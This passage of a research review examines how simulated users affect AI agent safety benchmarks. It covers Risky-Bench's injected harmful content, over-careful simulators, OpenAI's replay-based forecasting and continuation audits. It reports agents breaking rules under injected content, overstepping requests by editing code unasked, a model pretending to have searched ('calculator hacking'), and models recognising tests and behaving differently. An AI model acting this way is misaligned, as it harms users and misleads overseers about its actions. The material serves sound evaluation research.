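Zhou, Kim and colleagues found the opposite pattern in scenarios with tools, where most agents were safer with well-meaning users. The simulated users sometimes supplied missing information when the agent asked, which helped it avoid mistakes. The two results are compatible because the danger from a well-meaning user depends on the hazards in the task and how much the user helps.

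They also compared full conversations with single user messages in the same 39 scenarios, which had malicious users and no tools. For an agent built on GPT-4-turbo, full conversations produced more unsafe runs in two of the three groups of scenarios, up to three times as many. Malicious users are evidently harder to handle when they can respond to a refusal.

### Risky-Bench and its second simulated user

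*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sets 15 rules for agents that handle food delivery, in-store services and travel bookings. For example, an agent must not order food containing something the user is known to be allergic to, or pay before the user has confirmed. The benchmark alters ordinary tasks to include harmful content that pushes the agent to break a rule. This content can come from the user's requests, the surroundings (such as shop listings), tool results, the agent's memory or its system instructions. There are 50 tasks for each of these five sources in each of the three domains, or 750 in all.

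GPT-4.1 plays the user and first judges whether the agent broke a rule, and two people then check its judgement. The judge counts unsuccessful attempts to break a rule, so an agent that makes one still fails the test if the simulated user objects afterwards. Seven agents broke the rules in 25% to 60% of tasks.

To see whether the choice of simulated user mattered, Zheng and colleagues reran the delivery tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 in that role. The table gives each agent's unsafe rate, averaged over the five routes.

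| Agent | GPT-4.1 as user | Claude Opus 4.6 as user | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 63.2% | 57.0% | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.2% | 52.8% | −4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.6% | 46.2% | −3.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.8% | 54.4% | +5.6 |
| Qwen-Plus | 42.8% | 38.8% | −4.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 38.0% | 34.6% | −3.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.0% | 25.2% | +1.2 |
| All seven | 46.2% | 44.1% | −2.1 |

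(The study prints overall rates of 59.2% for Doubao and 40.8% for Qwen with GPT-4.1 as the user, but these don't match its own figures for the separate routes.)

The average moved very little. GPT-4.1 went from fourth most unsafe to second, although Zheng and colleagues report minor fluctuations and no change in the ranking.

Some of the rates for single routes changed much more. When the harmful content was in the user's requests, GPT-4.1's unsafe rate rose from 22% to 38%. When it was in the system instructions, Qwen-Plus's rate fell from 66% to 41%. Each rate is based on about 50 tasks, so a 16-point change is eight tasks. If the two sets of runs were independent samples, the standard error of each of these differences would be 9 or 10 points. Only the Qwen-Plus pair, out of 35 pairs of rates, would then differ significantly at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two such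 pairs.

Despite the large changes, the test is too small to show whether the simulated user mattered. Reliably detecting a rise from 22% to 38% would take about 125 tasks per rate. The calculation may exaggerate the role of chance, because both sets of runs used the same tasks and the agents' settings kept randomness low. Running the tasks twice with GPT-4.1 as the user would show how much the rates vary between runs with the same setup.

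Grouping the results by route gives a hint that the simulated user did matter:

| Source of the harmful content | GPT-4.1 as user | Claude Opus 4.6 as user | Average change per agent, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | 69.1% | 64.9% | 9.4 points |
| User's requests | 20.3% | 19.4% | 7.1 points |
| Agent's memory | 56.3% | 50.1% | 6.1 points |
| Surroundings | 11.1% | 11.4% | 3.7 points |
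| Tool results | 74.3% | 74.9% | 2.3 points |

The results changed more in the first three rows, where what the user says helps cause the harm, than in the last two, where the user is an ordinary customer. The average for the user's requests fell by less than a point because some agents did better and others did worse.

Adding the safety rules to the agents' instructions cut the average unsafe rate for harmful user requests from 20.3% to 4.6%, a far larger change than switching the simulated user made. A developer could therefore trust that result with either simulator, but shouldn't rank two agents whose unsafe rates differ by only 5 percentage points.

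GPT-4.1 was also the only agent that shared a model with the default simulated user, and its overall rate rose the most when another model played the user. This could easily be chance, since there was only one such agent, but self-play driving policies also did better among copies of themselves.

Both models in the swap played the same written role, and Zheng and colleagues compared neither with real people. If both differ from real customers in the same way, their results will agree but be biased. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) had five experts rate the realism of six candidate simulators, then used the chosen one, Claude Sonnet 5, as the user for every model tested. This keeps the simulator constant, but it doesn't show how far the results are from those with people. In the tau-bench studies, simulators that behaved more like people didn't reliably reproduce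 the agent's success rate with people.

### Simulated users who are too careful

Many kinds of harm happen only when a person is careless, such as by pasting a password into a chat or approving a payment without reading it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, tested whether language models can imitate how people handle such risks. They turned 15 published studies of people into 30 tests and ran them with 12 models. The models averaged between 50 and 64 on a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely the simulated results matched the published ones.

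A low score doesn't by itself mean that a model is too careful. For the tests of behaviour, the score uses only a ratio:

```
ratio = rate of the behaviour in one condition / rate in the other condition
```

If 80% of simulated people disclose something on a casual website and 40% on a formal one, the ratio is 2. If only 2% and 1% disclose it, the ratio and the score are the same, although the second group is far more guarded. The evidence of excessive care comes from individual tests and from the reasons the models gave.

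In one question, the researchers asked simulated people whether they shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away. When the models were given descriptions written for that test, 754 of 759 simulated people chose the highest answer. With more general descriptions of each person's attitude to privacy, 461 did, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. In another test, simulated people with the general descriptions gave false information in at least 99 of 100 cases, whether or not the website linked to a privacy policy. In the original experiment, the link had made a difference.

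Li and colleagues conclude that simulated people often overapply security rules or behave in idealised ways, and urge caution about using them in safety tests. Some simulated people showed the opposite error and were uniformly careless. Larger models were often no better at imitating people. GPT-4.1 had the lowest average score, 10 points below the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers suggest that more capable models may be worse at imitating the shortcuts people take.

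The models in this study answered surveys and made single decisions. They weren't directing an agent, so the effect on sandbox results is an inference. A simple model shows how large it could be:

```
unsafe rate = h · (1 − a · c)
```

Here `h` is the share of tasks in which the agent is about to do something harmful, `a` is the chance that it asks the user first, and `c` is the chance that the user then stops it. Suppose agent A is about to do harm in 10% of tasks but always asks first, while agent B is about to do harm in 4% and never asks. Suppose also that real users stop 30% of the harmful actions they are asked about, and careful simulated users stop 90%.

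| Users | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 7% | 4% |
| Careful simulated users | 1% | 4% |

The simulated users hide six sevenths of agent A's failures and reverse the ranking. Scoring every attempt, as Zheng and colleagues do, avoids part of this problem, because the judge can count what the agent proposed even if the user rejected it. It doesn't help when the careful user prevents the situation, for example by refusing to type a password that the agent could have leaked.

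Testers can write the careless act into the user's instructions, so that it doesn't depend on the simulator's judgement. They can also ask the simulator to weigh safety against effort. When Li and colleagues did this with four models, the average score rose by 2.55 points, and simulated people mentioned convenience much more often. One simulated person who had claimed to be extremely motivated to take every security step now preferred to take only the most important ones.

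### Replaying real conversations

Testers can avoid simulating the user by starting from recorded conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and cuts each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and a language model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about its use of tools. After the release, OpenAI runs the same check on real conversations to see how accurately the test predicted the new model's misbehaviour.

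This last step gives OpenAI the failure rate of the same policy among real people, which driving researchers rarely have. Over three releases, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Among cases where the frequency of misbehaviour changed by at least half and the method could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time.

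For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, so the forecast was about 95% too low.

This is considerably more realistic because the users bring their own problems, typing mistakes and carelessness. Log replay in driving fails when the recorded cars need to react to the test car. Williams and colleagues avoid this problem by stopping after one reply, before the user would have had to react.

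However, the test misses everything the user would have said next. Suppose someone asks an agent to clear out old files, and the agent asks whether it may delete a whole folder. The replay ends there with no harm done. With a real user, the outcome would depend on whether they checked the folder before saying yes. An agent that asks first therefore looks safe even if its proposals are bad, while one that deletes the folder at once is counted as unsafe.

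The recorded part of the conversation also contains the old model's replies, and a new model might have provoked different messages from the user several turns earlier. Williams and colleagues measured the effect of this by comparing GPT-5.4's replies in conversations begun with GPT-5.2 to its replies in conversations begun with GPT-5.4. The largest error from this source was about 2.5-fold. Most of the 21-fold error on calculator hacking came from differences between the test software and the real product.

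In early experiments, simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, which suggests that the missing reactions matter little for these 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ordinary chats. But the checker assesses a single reply, so it can't detect harm that builds up over several. The main forecasts also excluded coding agents, business accounts and conversations with attached files.

Researchers without access to private logs can use public ones. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations.

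In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off real coding sessions partway and had a language model simulate the tools and play the user for up to three more exchanges. They steered the sessions towards situations in which an agent might do more than the user wanted. In one, the user only asks how or why something works, and the test is whether the agent starts changing the code anyway. Kimi K3 did so about twice as often as the second-highest of the three models tested.

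Across 900 such tests, the rate of the behaviour ranged from 1% to 94% depending on the situation and model. An overall score for doing too much varied more between situations than between models. Because the researchers chose the situations, the rates don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in normal use.

Lim and Neo also asked a language model to pick the more realistic of two sessions, one of which was always real. It picked the continued sessions 42% of the time, about as often as the real sessions they came from (43%), and sessions invented from scratch 29% of the time. The continued sessions look more realistic as a whole, but the comparison is weaker evidence about the simulated user, because each continued session begins with a real user's messages. A judge that relied mainly on those messages would give almost the same result however artificial the added ones were.

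### Whether models recognise a simulated user

A model that recognises a test may behave more safely than it would with real people, which would bias the unsafe rate downwards, and simulated users could make the test recognisable. In *TRACER* (2026), people saw two conversations, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and had to pick the real one. They were right over 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the user, but only 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, when the model had been trained to simulate users. Similarly, raters in *PersonaForge* (2026) judged its simulated users to be human 72% of the time, compared with 75% for real users, though this comparison used only 16 conversations of each kind.

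These results concern human raters. The model under test sees one conversation and has no real one next to it for comparison.

Models can recognise many tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, along with 5.38% of real conversations. But it relied mainly on the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Several of these tests have no simulated person, so the result doesn't show that models recognise artificial users.

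The continued coding sessions come closer to testing that. The model's output raised the possibility of a test in five of the 900 sessions but never stated outright that it was in one. The real sessions had one such case in 100. In Kimi K3's cases, the clues were a locked file and an invented identifier, not the user's messages. Imitation tools can therefore reveal a test even when the user seems genuine.

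Counts like these include only suspicions that the model writes down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies models that may notice a test without saying so. It uses pairs of opening lines, one describing the other party as a real user and one as an AI evaluator. Such a pair can isolate the effect of the model's belief about the user if everything else stays the same.

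There is less evidence on behaviour. In tests of alignment, which check whether a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Williams and colleagues also found that such thoughts affected the model's decisions more often in those tests than in replayed conversations, according to a language model that read the reasoning. These results don't separate the effect of an artificial user from that of an artificial task. A more direct experiment would run the same safety tasks with an ordinary simulated user and with one that people can't tell from a real person, then compare how often the agent acted unsafely. The two users would need to be equally careful, or differences in how often they stopped the agent would also affect the results.
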